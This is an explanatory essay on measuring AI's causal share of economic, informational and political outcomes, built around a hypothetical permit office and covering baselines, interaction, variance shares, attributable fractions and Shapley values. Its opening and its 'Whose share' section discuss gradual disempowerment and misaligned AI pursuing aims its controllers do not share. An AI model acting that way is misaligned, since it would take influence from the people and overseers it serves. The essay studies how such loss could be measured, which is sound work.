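# Measuring AI's causal share of economic, informational and political outcomes

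## What a share of an outcome could mean

Measuring AI's causal share of an economic, informational or political outcome means working out how much of it was caused by AI systems and how much by people. The outcome may be a year's GDP growth, the articles people read, a vote share or a set of decisions on permit applications. Epidemiologists, lawyers and statisticians have long faced the same problem with other causes that act together, such as smoking and asbestos in lung cancer, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

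One reason to want such a measure is the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to run, which gives institutions a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Both protections weaken as AI replaces that labour and thought. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is true of some oil states now. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Losses in one area also spread to others, because economic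 power brings political and cultural power. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and the loss may be irreversible.

No single event marks such a loss, and prosperity could hide it, because GDP might grow and public services improve while human influence shrinks. This could happen even if each AI system does what its operators ask. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that society must be able to detect and quantify disempowerment. They list candidate metrics but concede that many of the systems in question offer no external reference point to measure against. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same worry about armed forces, where small losses of control could go unnoticed until people have already ceded authority, and calls for a formal framework that defines the term clearly.

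### Interventions, counterfactuals and baselines

A hypothetical permit office decides 100 applications a week. It can use a default rule (such as approving everything), an officer's judgement, an AI system's output, or the officer and AI together. The number of correct decisions in each case is as follows.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without officer | 50 | 80 |
| With officer | 70 | 90 |

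The table rests on a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others. In the office, the number of correct decisions depends on the officer, the AI and the difficulty of the applications. Whether the AI is on may also depend on other things, such as how busy the week is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains an intervention as setting one variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving every other rule in place. If the office uses the AI only in weeks full of hard applications, a comparison of weeks with and without AI will mix the AI's effect with that of the hard applications. Tossing a coin each Monday to decide whether to use the AI is an intervention that avoids this problem, and randomised trials work on the same principle.

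A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened under some alternative. If the office had switched off the AI and kept the officer, 70 decisions would have been correct instead of 90. The difference of 20 is the AI's counterfactual impact, measured against the baseline of an officer working alone. With no officer, the AI would get 80 decisions right and the default rule 50, so the AI's impact against the default rule is 30. Both figures are correct for their baselines, so a claim about AI's impact is incomplete unless it states the baseline.

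Even "no AI" can mean more than one baseline. In *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, Levine (2006) argues that the fraction of disease epidemiologists attribute to a risk factor doesn't show how much disease is preventable unless someone specifies the intervention that would remove the factor. Better diets, liposuction and a catastrophe could all make obesity rarer, with very different effects on the number of deaths. Similarly, if the permit office switched its AI off overnight, one officer would have to handle the work alone. If the office had never bought the AI, it might have spent the money on a second officer and got 78 decisions right, in which case the AI's impact is 12.

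Baselines can also move. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over. Suppose the officer's unaided score sinks from 70 to 60 while the joint score stays at 90. The AI's counterfactual impact rises from 20 to 30, although the AI has not improved and applicants are no better served; all that has changed is that the officer has become worse at the job. One remedy is to freeze the baseline. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper on people who rely on an AI adviser, defines an index of disempowerment at time *t* as

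Dis(*t*) = V(alone, at the start) − E[V(with the adviser, from *t* on)].

The first term is what the person could have attained at the outset with no adviser. The second is the expected value of what the person attains after living with the advice until time *t*. Both terms use the goals the person held at the start, so the standard doesn't drop if the person's skills fade or tastes change. The drawback is that the index compares people with a past self whose goals they may have had good reasons to give up.

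### Four questions in one word

The phrase "AI's share" runs together at least four quantities, and the permit office gives a different answer for each.

The simplest meaning is a share of the outcome's total level. With the officer in place, the AI accounts for 20 of the 90 correct decisions, or 22%. Someone who cares only about the improvement over the default rule would divide the 20 by 40 instead and report 50%.

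Growth statistics measure how much of a change over time AI produced. Suppose the office got 60 decisions right last year, when the officer worked alone from a confusing form. This year, a clearer form added 10 and the AI added 20. AI produced two-thirds of the rise but accounts for only 22% of the level. If nothing changes next year, AI will contribute nothing to growth, but switching it off would still mean 20 fewer correct decisions. A finding that AI added little to growth in some year therefore doesn't rule out heavy dependence on it.

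Researchers who compare many cases often report a share of variance, the fraction of the differences between cases that goes with differences in one cause. Suppose half the offices in a region use AI and score 90, while the other half score 70 and are otherwise identical. AI explains all of the difference between offices. Once every office adopts it, they all score 90 and AI explains none of the difference between them, although it now raises the score everywhere. Public health has a real example of a major cause that explains little variance. Marmot (2001), in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, reports from a study of British civil servants that age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the individual variance in lung cancer mortality, although smokers made up 95% of those who died of the disease. Most smokers never die of lung cancer, so smoking is a poor predictor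 of which individuals will. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, had earlier made the general point that when everyone in a population has the same exposure to a necessary cause, comparisons within that population fail to detect it. Studies of a technology nearing universal use are likely to have the same problem.

The fourth quantity is responsibility for a single event. An applicant who appeals a refusal wants to know whether the AI caused that refusal, not what it does on average. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) illustrates the difference with the example of Ann, who has a headache. Before taking an aspirin, she wonders whether it will help, which is a question about the effects of a cause. If she takes it and feels better, she may then wonder whether the aspirin was the reason, which is a question about the cause of an effect. The second question is harder because,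 as *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) points out, even the best possible evidence about a treatment's effects generally does not determine the probability that it caused a particular outcome.

In the permit office, for example, a perfect trial would establish that 90 of 100 decisions are right with the AI and 70 are right without it. If the AI never causes an error the officer would have avoided, exactly 20 of the 90 correct decisions needed the AI. But if the officer alone would have got right the 10 decisions that go wrong with the AI, then the AI prevented 30 errors and caused 10, and the totals are the same. The chance that a randomly chosen correct decision needed the AI is therefore between 22% and 33%, and a larger trial of the same kind would not narrow that range.

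Something can be responsible for an outcome that would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who take aim at a dictator. One fires and the other, seeing this, holds back, but would otherwise have fired. The first assassin plainly killed the dictator, even though he would have died anyway. The philosopher David Lewis's theory treats a cause as something that makes a difference, so he had to extend it to chains of intermediate events, such as the bullet's flight, to count the first shot as a cause. Similar cases occur every day in offices, as when an AI drafts a refusal and an officer who would have refused anyway signs it. The decision would have been the same without the AI, but it came about through the AI's draft.

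### Whose share

The terms "AI" and "people" are no more precise than "share". If the office could replace its AI within a day with a rival product that scores 88 alongside the officer, the impact of that one system is 2, while the impact of all AI is 20. Adding up the impacts of individual products would therefore miss almost all of AI's impact.

People also make decisions both before and after the AI makes its recommendation. The developer chose the data and the threshold at which the system recommends refusal, a manager bought it, and the officer decides when to follow it. The developer's choices affect applicants only through the AI, so crediting the full effect to the AI and then crediting the developer as well counts the same effect twice. Separate baselines avoid this by comparing the developer's threshold with a different one and the AI system with having no AI.

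A measure that treats people as a single group can hide how unevenly influence is divided among them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the hypothesis, argues that if AI systems reliably serve those who control them, income and state power will stay with a small number of capital owners, executives and officials, while nearly everyone else loses their influence. The critique calls this a concentration of power and considers it unlikely that all of humanity would be disempowered unless the AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its controllers do not share. If that is right, a measure could assign people 100% of the influence over an economy in which most people had none.

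The meaning of a share also depends on scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) distinguishes the disempowerment of individuals when they use an AI assistant from the more permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It also describes how the first could lead to the second. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the teams' output departs from what people value, so will a growing part of the economy and culture.

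A large AI share does not necessarily mean that people have lost influence. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* observes that everyone might use AI to write all their code without being disempowered in any important sense. The table of scores would be the same for a permit officer who sets the AI's criteria and overrules it at will as for one who signs whatever appears on the screen, although the first may have more say over permits than before and the second has less.

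### The part that belongs to neither

Suppose all of this is settled, with the level of correct decisions as the outcome, one officer and one AI as the causes, and the default rule as the baseline. The shares still don't add up to the total. Removing the AI from the full office lowers the score from 90 to 70, a loss of 20. Removing only the officer lowers it from 90 to 80, a loss of 10. Removing both leaves the default rule's score of 50, a loss of 40. The separate losses add up to only 30, because the other 10 correct decisions are lost only when both are removed.

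Counting upward from the default rule misses in the other direction. The officer adds 20 and the AI adds 30, which makes 50, or 10 more than the pair achieves. This mismatch is the interaction, and on the additive scale its size is

90 − 70 − 80 + 50 = −10.

It is negative because the officer and the AI overlap. In the simplest breakdown that fits the table, 50 decisions come out right whatever happens, 20 need the AI, 10 need the officer, and either one would get the remaining 10 right. If one contributor is removed, the other still gets those 10 right, so they don't count towards the loss from removing either one. Other breakdowns fit the table equally well. For example, either one might get 20 decisions right, while 10 need both, 10 need only the AI and none need only the officer.

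When causes depend on each other, their shares instead add up to more than 100%. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses lung cancer rates of 0.12% among people with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. For a worker with both exposures, removing smoking would eliminate 85% of the risk and removing asbestos would eliminate 79%, for a total of 164%. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) describes an additive and a multiplicative scale for measuring interaction, and even the sign of the interaction can depend on which is used. Smoking and asbestos strongly reinforce each other on the additive scale, but their interaction is slightly negative on the multiplicative scale. Separately they raise the risk about 8-fold and 5.6-fold,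 which would multiply to 44-fold, but the rate with both is 38 times the rate with neither.

Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, concluded that nobody can assign amounts to the interacting causes of a single event. If two men lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of brick. Luo and colleagues do assign amounts, with 51.77% for smoking, 45.57% for asbestos and the rest for background risk. Their rule assigns everything to a cause that acted alone and half each to two active causes, whether the cancer needed both or either would have sufficed. The equal split is an assumption that can be defended as fair, but it cannot be derived from the cancer rates. The same is true of how the Shapley value divides a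 joint effect, which is by averaging what each contributor adds over all the orders in which the contributors could join.

The 10 unassigned decisions are the central difficulty in measuring AI's share of any outcome. Better data would not remove it, because even a complete log of which applications the officer and the AI could each have decided correctly alone would not determine how to assign those 10.

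## Splitting variance between AI and people

The permit office's records can at least show how its score varies with the use of AI. Researchers in many fields have settled for that easier question. According to Lewontin, they could not say how much of a man's height came from his genes and how much from his environment, so they asked what proportion of the differences between people was associated with each, usually using analysis of variance. He objects that this method quietly replaces the original question with a different one.

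### First-order and total shares

Variance is the average squared distance of an outcome from its mean. Call the outcome Y, the state of the AI A (on or off, for example) and the state of the human side H (officer present or absent). The law of total variance splits the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | A]) + E[Var(Y | A)].

E[Y | A] is the average outcome for a given state of the AI, so Var(E[Y | A]) measures how far apart those averages lie. Var(Y | A) is the variance that remains among cases with the AI in the same state, and the E in front of it takes the average over the states. The first-order Sobol index, which bears the name of the mathematician Ilya Sobol', is the part that goes with the AI divided by the whole:

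S_A = Var(E[Y | A]) / Var(Y).

The AI may also affect the outcome through its interaction with the human side. The total Sobol index includes that as well:

T_A = E[Var(Y | H)] / Var(Y).

T_A is the fraction of the variance that remains, on average, after fixing the human side. Swapping A and H gives S_H and T_H. If A and H vary independently and nothing else affects Y, then S_A, S_H and the interaction's share add up to 1, and T_A equals S_A plus the interaction's share.

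Suppose the permit office tosses one coin each week to decide whether the officer works and another to decide whether the AI is on. The four possible scores (50, 70, 80 and 90) are then equally likely, with a mean of 72.5 and a variance of 218.75. Weeks with the AI average 85 and weeks without it average 60, each 12.5 from the mean, so the AI accounts for 12.5 squared, or 156.25, of the variance. Weeks with the officer average 80 and weeks without the officer average 65, each 7.5 from the mean, so the officer accounts for 56.25. The remaining 6.25 comes from the interaction between the two. The first-order shares are therefore 71% for the AI and 26% for the officer, and the interaction makes up the other 3%. The total indices are 74% and 29%, which add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

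The first-order shares and the interaction do at least add up, but squaring has changed the proportions. The AI's average effect of 25 decisions is 1.7 times the officer's 15, while its variance is 2.8 times as large. The overlap of 10 decisions, a quarter of the improvement over the default rule, has shrunk to 3%. (Measures that use entropy instead of variance don't square distances.)

In other cases the interaction is everything. Suppose half the officers in a region scan documents in one format and half in another, scored +1 and −1, and that each office's AI reads only one of the two formats. The outcome is Y = H × A, which is +1 when the formats match and −1 when they don't. If the formats are independent and equally common, the average outcome for a given AI is

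E[Y | A] = A × E[H] = A × 0 = 0,

whichever AI it is. S_A is therefore zero, S_H is zero by the same reasoning, and the interaction accounts for all of the variance. Both total indices are 100%. A researcher who reported only first-order shares would conclude that neither officers nor AI mattered, although switching either one's format would reverse the result in every office. The Shapley value would give each side half.

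Even the AI's first-order share depends on how many officers use each format. If 80% adopt the +1 format, the mean of H becomes 0.6 and that share rises from zero to 36%, although the AI systems have not changed.

### The share during adoption

AI's share of variance, which vanishes once every office has adopted it, starts to fall at the halfway point. Suppose that a fraction p of offices use an AI that raises the score by d in each of them. The mean rises by pd. Offices with the AI lie (1 − p)d above the new mean and those without it lie pd below, so the variance due to the AI is

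p × (1 − p)²d² + (1 − p) × p²d² = p(1 − p)d².

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. If d = 20 and other differences between offices contribute a variance of 100, adoption would look like this.

| Offices using AI | Rise in average score | Variance due to AI | AI's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 36 | 26% |
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 90% | 18 | 36 | 26% |
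| 100% | 20 | 0 | 0% |

AI's share of the variance can be 26% both in a region where few offices use AI and in one where almost all do. A falling share could mean that offices are giving AI up or that the last few are adopting it. As a measure of gradual disempowerment, the share would decline throughout the second half of adoption, just as switching the AI off became more disruptive. Differences between AI products could keep the share above zero after every office had bought one, but it would then measure how much the choice of product matters, not how much AI itself matters.

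Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, describes a prominent mistake of this kind. In 2015 the cancer researchers Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein compared tissues and found a correlation of 0.81 between lifetime cancer risk and the number of stem-cell divisions. They squared it to get 65% and concluded that random mutations accounted for most of the variation in risk, and environment and inheritance for only a third. Krieger quotes a thought experiment offered in reply. If the whole US population were exposed to a new carcinogen that doubled the rate of every cancer, the carcinogen would cause half of all cases. But because the researchers had calculated the correlation on a logarithmic scale, it would not change, and cell division would still "explain" two-thirds of the variation.

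### Lewontin's critique

Lewontin criticizes heritability, the share of the variance in a trait that goes with genetic differences, and especially the use of heritability estimates for IQ to argue that schooling could do little. His main objection is that this share describes only one population at one time. He calls the separation of causes "a pure illusion" because the variance attributed to genes depends on which environments are common, and the variance attributed to environment likewise depends on which genes are common.

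The permit office has the same problem. If the AI is on in 99% of weeks instead of being set by a fair coin, and the four scores stay the same, the AI's share of the variance drops from 71% to 19% and the officer's rises from 26% to 80%. The variance due to the officer also falls, from 56 to about 26, even though the officer works as often as before. This is because an officer adds only 10 correct decisions when the AI is on, compared with 20 when it is off, and the AI is now almost always on.

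Rothman and Greenland (2005) give an example from poultry farming in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*. Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks, but only if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, concludes that the trait comes from diet. Two firms could disagree about AI in the same way. If one gives the same assistant to staff of mixed ability, nearly all the differences in output will be associated with the staff. If the other gives different assistants to equally able staff, nearly all the differences will be associated with the AI. Shares measured in real data can vary as widely. Krieger reports that the four groups of factors in a well-known ranking of US counties by health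 explained 87.2% of the variation between counties in Wyoming and 2.7% in Arizona.

A factor's share of the variance can also differ greatly from the share that would disappear if that factor were held constant, as Lewontin shows. Suppose the permit office's AI is on in 90% of weeks and the officer works in half of them. The total variance is 88.75 and the AI's share is 63%. Keeping the AI on permanently would cut the variance to 25. Switching it off permanently would raise the variance to 100, because the score would then depend more heavily on whether the officer was in. The 63% is the average of these two percentage changes, with the fall weighted at 90% and the rise at 10%.

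Lewontin would instead study the norm of reaction, a table or curve that gives the outcome for every combination of causes. The office's four scores are a small example. He makes an exception for additive causes, where each adds the same amount whatever the state of the other. But even then, only the size of the effect carries over from one population to another, while the share of variance still depends on how common the cause is. In the adoption table, the AI adds exactly 20 everywhere, yet its share of variance goes from 26% up to 50% and down to zero.

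The effects of AI and people also may not be additive. Lewontin plots the survival of fruit-fly larvae of many genetic types at three temperatures, and many of the curves cross, so the type that does best at one temperature does worse at another. He adds that a small measured interaction proves little if the study covered a narrow range of conditions. For instance, a trial of an AI system with only experienced officers may find that it helps them all about equally, but that wouldn't show how it affects novices.

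### Causal strength, and the case for variance

In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober drew a related distinction between how much a cause contributed to an individual outcome and how much difference it made. When gravity and an electric charge both pull on a particle, Newtonian physics gives the size of each force, whatever is happening to other particles. An analysis of variance can't give the size of each cause's contribution to a single plant or permit, because its results depend on the rest of the population.

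Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, proposes to measure a cause's strength as the level of the effect with the cause as it is, minus the level with the cause at some baseline, holding background conditions fixed. This is the same quantity as counterfactual impact. In his invented example, plants of three breeds are grown with three fertilisers. Average height ranges from 20 to 80 units across fertilisers but only from 45 to 55 across breeds, so fertiliser accounts for 97% of the variance. A farmer might still gain more by changing the breed. Giving the best fertiliser to 40% of plants instead of a third, and each of the others to 30%, raises average height by 3 units, while switching every plant to the best breed raises it by 5. Likewise, a ministry could find that AI explains most of the differences between its offices and still gain more from training officers, if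 it can afford only a minor AI upgrade.

Northcott also disputes the common view that nobody can assign amounts to the causes of an individual outcome. Suppose, for example, that a plant of the best breed with the best fertiliser is 85 units tall. Its fertiliser contributed 30 units relative to the average fertiliser, and its breed contributed 5 relative to the normal breed. This is a fair but limited answer to Lewontin, because each amount is measured against a separate baseline and the amounts need not add up to the total. In the permit office, the same method still leaves 10 decisions unassigned.

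Lu and Bourrat (2022) defend variance measures in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*. They answer the objection that variance shares are specific to one population by pointing out that people often want to know what accounts for the actual differences in that population. They also argue that one can accept that genes and environments are both necessary for any trait and still ask which accounts for more of the variation. On their causal interpretation, heritability is the proportion by which eliminating genetic differences would reduce variance, if effects are additive and the causes vary independently.

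They concede that interaction undermines this reading. In one of their examples, two genetic types of plant grow at three temperatures. As the temperature rises, one type grows from 5 to 10 to 15 units and the other shrinks from 27 to 20 to 13. Temperature strongly affects every plant, but its effects on the two types nearly cancel, so it accounts for only 0.7 of a total variance of 49.7. Genes account for 25, or 50%. Yet the variance would fall by 66% if every plant were the first type, and by only 34% if every plant were the second.

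Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, traces much of the disagreement between Lewontin and the philosopher Neven Sesardic, who defends heritability, to different concepts of causation and different purposes. That seems right, and for some purposes variance is the right thing to measure. For example, an applicant may reasonably object that the chance of a correct decision depends on which office handles the file. If the complaint is about unequal treatment, the variance between offices is the outcome that matters, and AI's share of it is worth knowing.

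### Why attributable fractions exceed 100%

Epidemiologists have a measure that does not vanish when exposure becomes universal. The population attributable fraction is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred if nobody had been exposed to a risk factor. Krieger gives a common formula:

PAF = p_d × (RR − 1) / RR.

Here p_d is the proportion of cases that had the exposure, and RR, the relative risk, is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. If 30% of cases had the exposure and it triples the risk, the fraction is 0.3 × 2/3, or 20%. If everyone is exposed, it is 67%. In the adoption example, where the score was 70 before AI, the same calculation attributes 3% of correct decisions to AI at 10% adoption, 12.5% at half adoption and 22% at full adoption. Unlike the share of variance, this fraction rises with reliance.

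The drawback is that the fractions for different causes don't sum to 100%, as with the 164% for smoking and asbestos. Rothman and Greenland explain such totals with a model in which each case of disease results from a complete set of conditions, all necessary for that case. A cancer that needed both smoking and asbestos counts once under each. Because a case can need any number of conditions, the sum has no upper limit. Under this model, 100% of the cases of yellow shanks in the geneticists' dispute are attributable to genes and 100% to diet.

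So nobody can work out one cause's fraction by subtracting the others from 100%. Rothman and Greenland recall that US government scientists in the 1970s attributed as much as 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Some critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for too much to leave room for 40%, but that objection would be valid only if each cancer had a single cause. It would be the same mistake to argue that AI can account for at most a tenth of a firm's growth because management, capital and staff account for nine-tenths. A famous 1981 table of the causes of US cancer deaths, by the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto, invited this mistake. Krieger notes that its best estimates summed to 97%. Peto's 1985 revision gave almost identical figures but added a line giving the total as "200 or more".

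The fractions for multiple causes can sum to less than 100%, although Krieger says they must sum to more. In the permit office, where the officer and the AI overlap, the officer's fraction of the improvement over the default rule is 25% and the AI's is 50%, for a total of 75%.

### Information shares in financial markets

Finance has made the most practical use of variance shares. The same company's shares may trade on several exchanges, and economists want to know which exchange's prices reflect new information first. Hasbrouck (1995), in *One Security, Many Markets*, notes that these prices wander but never drift far apart, because traders would profit from any large gap. He models each price as a common underlying price plus temporary noise. An exchange's information share is the proportion of the variance of changes in the underlying price that comes from surprises on that exchange.

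With two exchanges, let e₁ and e₂ be the surprise price movements on each, and let w₁ and w₂ be the weights with which those movements pass permanently into the underlying price. The permanent change is w₁e₁ + w₂e₂. If the surprises are uncorrelated, the first exchange's information share is

w₁²Var(e₁) / [w₁²Var(e₁) + w₂²Var(e₂)].

An exchange that only copies another's prices after a delay gets a share of zero, no matter how much trading it hosts. Hasbrouck found that the New York Stock Exchange had a median share of 92.7% across the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index.

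Splitting the variance is harder when the surprises are correlated, as they are when both exchanges respond to the same news within the interval between two price records. The usual remedy is to rank the exchanges, giving the first credit for all the movement they have in common and the second credit only for what is left. Suppose the weights are both one half, the surprises both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The permanent change then has a variance of 0.9. The exchange ranked first gets 0.81 of this, or 90%, and the other gets 10%. Reversing the order reverses the shares, so the method shows only that each exchange contributed between 10% and 90%. The midpoint is 50%, as it would be for any two exchanges with equal weights and variances.

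More frequent price records narrow the bounds because they show which exchange moved first. This helps in markets with timestamps in microseconds. It would help much less in, for example, dividing a change in public opinion between AI chatbots and human commentators, because both respond to the same events and to each other over days or weeks.

Economists have also tried to separate machines from people within a market. In *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013) studied 120 US stocks in 2008 and 2009, using data that identified trades by 26 high-frequency trading firms, which use fast algorithms to buy and sell. They used a statistical model, rather than information shares, to split price movements into permanent changes, which they interpret as information, and temporary errors. The fast firms traded in the direction of the permanent changes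 and against the errors, and their trades predicted prices about three or four seconds ahead.

Every purchase is someone else's sale, so the other traders' net position must show the opposite pattern to the fast firms'. That pattern therefore doesn't establish that the machines found the information and everyone else supplied the errors. The other traders also included large banks with fast trading operations, which Brogaard and colleagues could not separate out in the data. As they acknowledge, nobody knows how the other traders would have behaved without the fast firms. People might have brought the same information into prices a few seconds later.

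### Errors shared by many users

The measures so far compare offices, plants or markets as if they were independent. When many people use the same AI model, its mistakes can affect all of them at once. Those mistakes may then account for most of the variance in the total outcome, even if they explain very little of the variance in any one user's outcome.

Suppose each of n offices makes an error in its weekly score of

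error = M + U,

where M is a mistake by the shared model, the same in every office that week, and U is the office's own error, independent of M and of the other offices' errors. Both average zero over time. Let the total variance of one office's error be σ², and let ρ be the fraction of it that comes from M. The law of total covariance splits the covariance between two offices' errors, which measures how far they move together, in the same way that the law of total variance splits variance. Once one knows M, the offices' remaining errors are unrelated, so the covariance is just the variance of M, or ρσ². The variance of the average error across all the offices is therefore

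ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

The offices' own errors cancel out as n grows, but the shared mistake does not. With 1,000 offices, a variance of 100 for each and a ρ of 5%, the model explains 5% of the variance in a single office's errors over time, but 98% of the variance in the average across offices (5 of 5.095). The typical size of the average error (its standard deviation) is about 2.3 decisions per office, compared with 0.3 if all the errors were independent.

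A comparison of offices within one week would miss this, because M is the same for all of them and the AI's share of the variance between them is therefore zero. To detect it, a researcher would need to follow the offices through many weeks or several versions of the model, or compare them with offices that use a different model. If the 1,000 offices were instead spread evenly over five models whose mistakes were unrelated, the typical average error would fall from 2.3 to about 1.0, although the AI's share of any single office's errors would still be 5%.

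## Splitting an effect with the Shapley value

The officer and the AI together get 40 more decisions right than the default rule, and none of the measures so far divides exactly those 40 between them. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953, is a way to divide what a team produces among its members. If the members join one at a time, each gets credit for how much the total rises when it joins, averaged over every order in which they could have joined. The permit office has only two orders, since either the officer or the AI joins first.

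| Order of joining | Added by AI | Added by officer |
|---|---|---|
| AI, then officer | 30 | 10 |
| Officer, then AI | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

The AI therefore gets credit for 25 decisions, or 62.5% of the improvement, and the officer gets credit for 15, or 37.5%. Each value is 5 less than what that player adds alone, so the two split their overlap of 10 equally.

For larger teams, let v(S) be the improvement over the baseline when only the players in the coalition S take part. The Shapley value of player i among n players is

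φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the fraction of orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, join before i.

*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) lists the four axioms behind this formula. Efficiency means the values add up to the whole improvement. Symmetry means two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value. A null player, who adds nothing to any coalition, gets zero. Additivity means a player's value for the sum of two outcomes is the sum of its values for each, so the office could calculate shares for building permits and parking permits separately and add them up. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four.

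### Who counts as a player

Suppose the office buys a second AI that is interchangeable with the first. Having both is no better than having one, so the improvement to divide is still 40. The officer joins first in a third of the possible orders and adds 20. In the rest, at least one AI is already there and the officer adds 10, so the officer's average contribution is 13.3. The two AI systems split the other 26.7 equally, getting 13.3 each. The officer's share has dropped from 37.5% to 33.3%, although the officer does the same work and the office gets the same number of decisions right.

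With nine such systems, the officer would get 11 and each AI 3.2. Listing more officers can raise the human share instead. If the office has one AI and two interchangeable officers, the AI gets 23.3 and the officers share 16.7. Anyone who wanted to report a high human share could list the staff individually and the AI as a single system.

Removing either AI system alone has no effect, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though removing both would lose 20 decisions. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that counterfactual impact misleads when an outcome has several contributors and that the Shapley value does better. Which measure is better depends on the decision being made. A manager thinking of cancelling one of the two subscriptions needs to know that nothing would change, and 13.3 would be the wrong figure to act on. Someone who wants to know how far the office relies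 on AI as a whole can remove both systems at once.

Grouping the players can stop the officer's share from shrinking. The Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, extends the Shapley value by dividing the total between groups first and then within each group. Chantreuil and Trannoy (2011), in *Inequality decomposition values*, find it useful for dividing income inequality among sources of income. If the two AI systems form one group, the officer gets 15 again and each AI gets 12.5. But the officer's share depends on which groups somebody chooses. If the officer and the first AI are grouped because they belong to the same department, and the second AI is an outside service, the officer gets 12.5.

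The AI's share also depends on the baseline. If the alternative is a closed office that decides nothing, there are 90 correct decisions to divide instead of 40. The AI adds 80 when it joins first and 20 when it joins second, for an average of 50, and the officer's average is 40. The AI's share therefore falls from 62.5% to 56%.

Each player can also have its own baseline. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides credit among an AI agent's successive actions to separate skill from luck. It lists three possible baselines: random actions, a fixed reference policy and the agent's own usual behaviour. With the last of these, an agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets no credit, however good its choices are. For example, an officer who decided every application by the same sound rule would get no credit, because replacing any decision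 with the usual one would change nothing.

Some players do harm and get negative values. If the AI's value were 30 and the officer's were −20, the net improvement would be 10 and the AI's share of it would be 300%. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, avoid such figures by dividing each player's absolute value by the sum of the absolute values, which gives 60% and 40%. These percentages show how strongly each player moved the outcome in either direction, but they are no longer shares of the improvement.

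### Shapley effects for variance

The same rule can divide variance. The statistician Art Owen proved in 2014 that if causes vary independently, each one's Shapley value is the variance it accounts for by itself plus an equal share of the variance from every interaction it belongs to. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* named these values Shapley effects. When coin tosses decide whether the officer and the AI work, splitting the interaction's 3% equally gives the AI 73% of the variance and the officer 27%. These shares add up to 100%, and each lies between that player's first-order and total Sobol indices. Like other shares of variance, the AI's Shapley effect falls to zero once every office uses the same AI.

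Owen and Prieur recommend Shapley effects mainly for correlated causes. An older extension of analysis of variance can give such causes negative shares, so that a cause with no influence ranks above one that matters. Shapley effects are never negative, but they can give a share to a cause that has no effect. In one of their examples, the outcome depends on only one variable, but a second variable, whose correlation with the first is ρ, gets a share of ρ²/2. Suppose officers' experience alone determines their offices' scores, and offices with experienced officers tend to use more AI. If the correlation between experience and AI use is 0.8, AI use gets 32% of the variance even if it has no effect on the scores.

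### Correlations and interventions

The useless AI gets credit because its presence helps to predict the score. Setting the amount of AI use from outside would not change the score, so a calculation that uses interventions instead of observed correlations gives the AI zero credit.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to calculate the value of a coalition. In its example, an employee's salary depends on age, education and seniority, and education affects seniority. To find the value of education alone, the marginal method fixes a level of education and draws age and seniority from the whole workforce, which ignores the promotions a degree can bring. The conditional method draws both from people who have that level of education, so a degree appears to change people's ages. The interventional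 method sets the level of education, lets seniority respond and leaves age unchanged.

Shapley values of this third kind are called do-Shapley values, and Yonghan Jung and colleagues introduced them in 2022. The value of a coalition S is

v(S) = E[Y | do(S = s)],

the average outcome after an intervention sets the variables in S to their actual values s. The similar term "causal Shapley value" often refers to a 2020 method that applies interventions to explain a model's prediction instead of the outcome itself. As *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows, the two can disagree sharply when a model makes predictions from the consequences of an outcome. For example, a model might estimate a permit office's error rate from the number of complaints. Changing the number of complaints would change the estimate but not the error rate.

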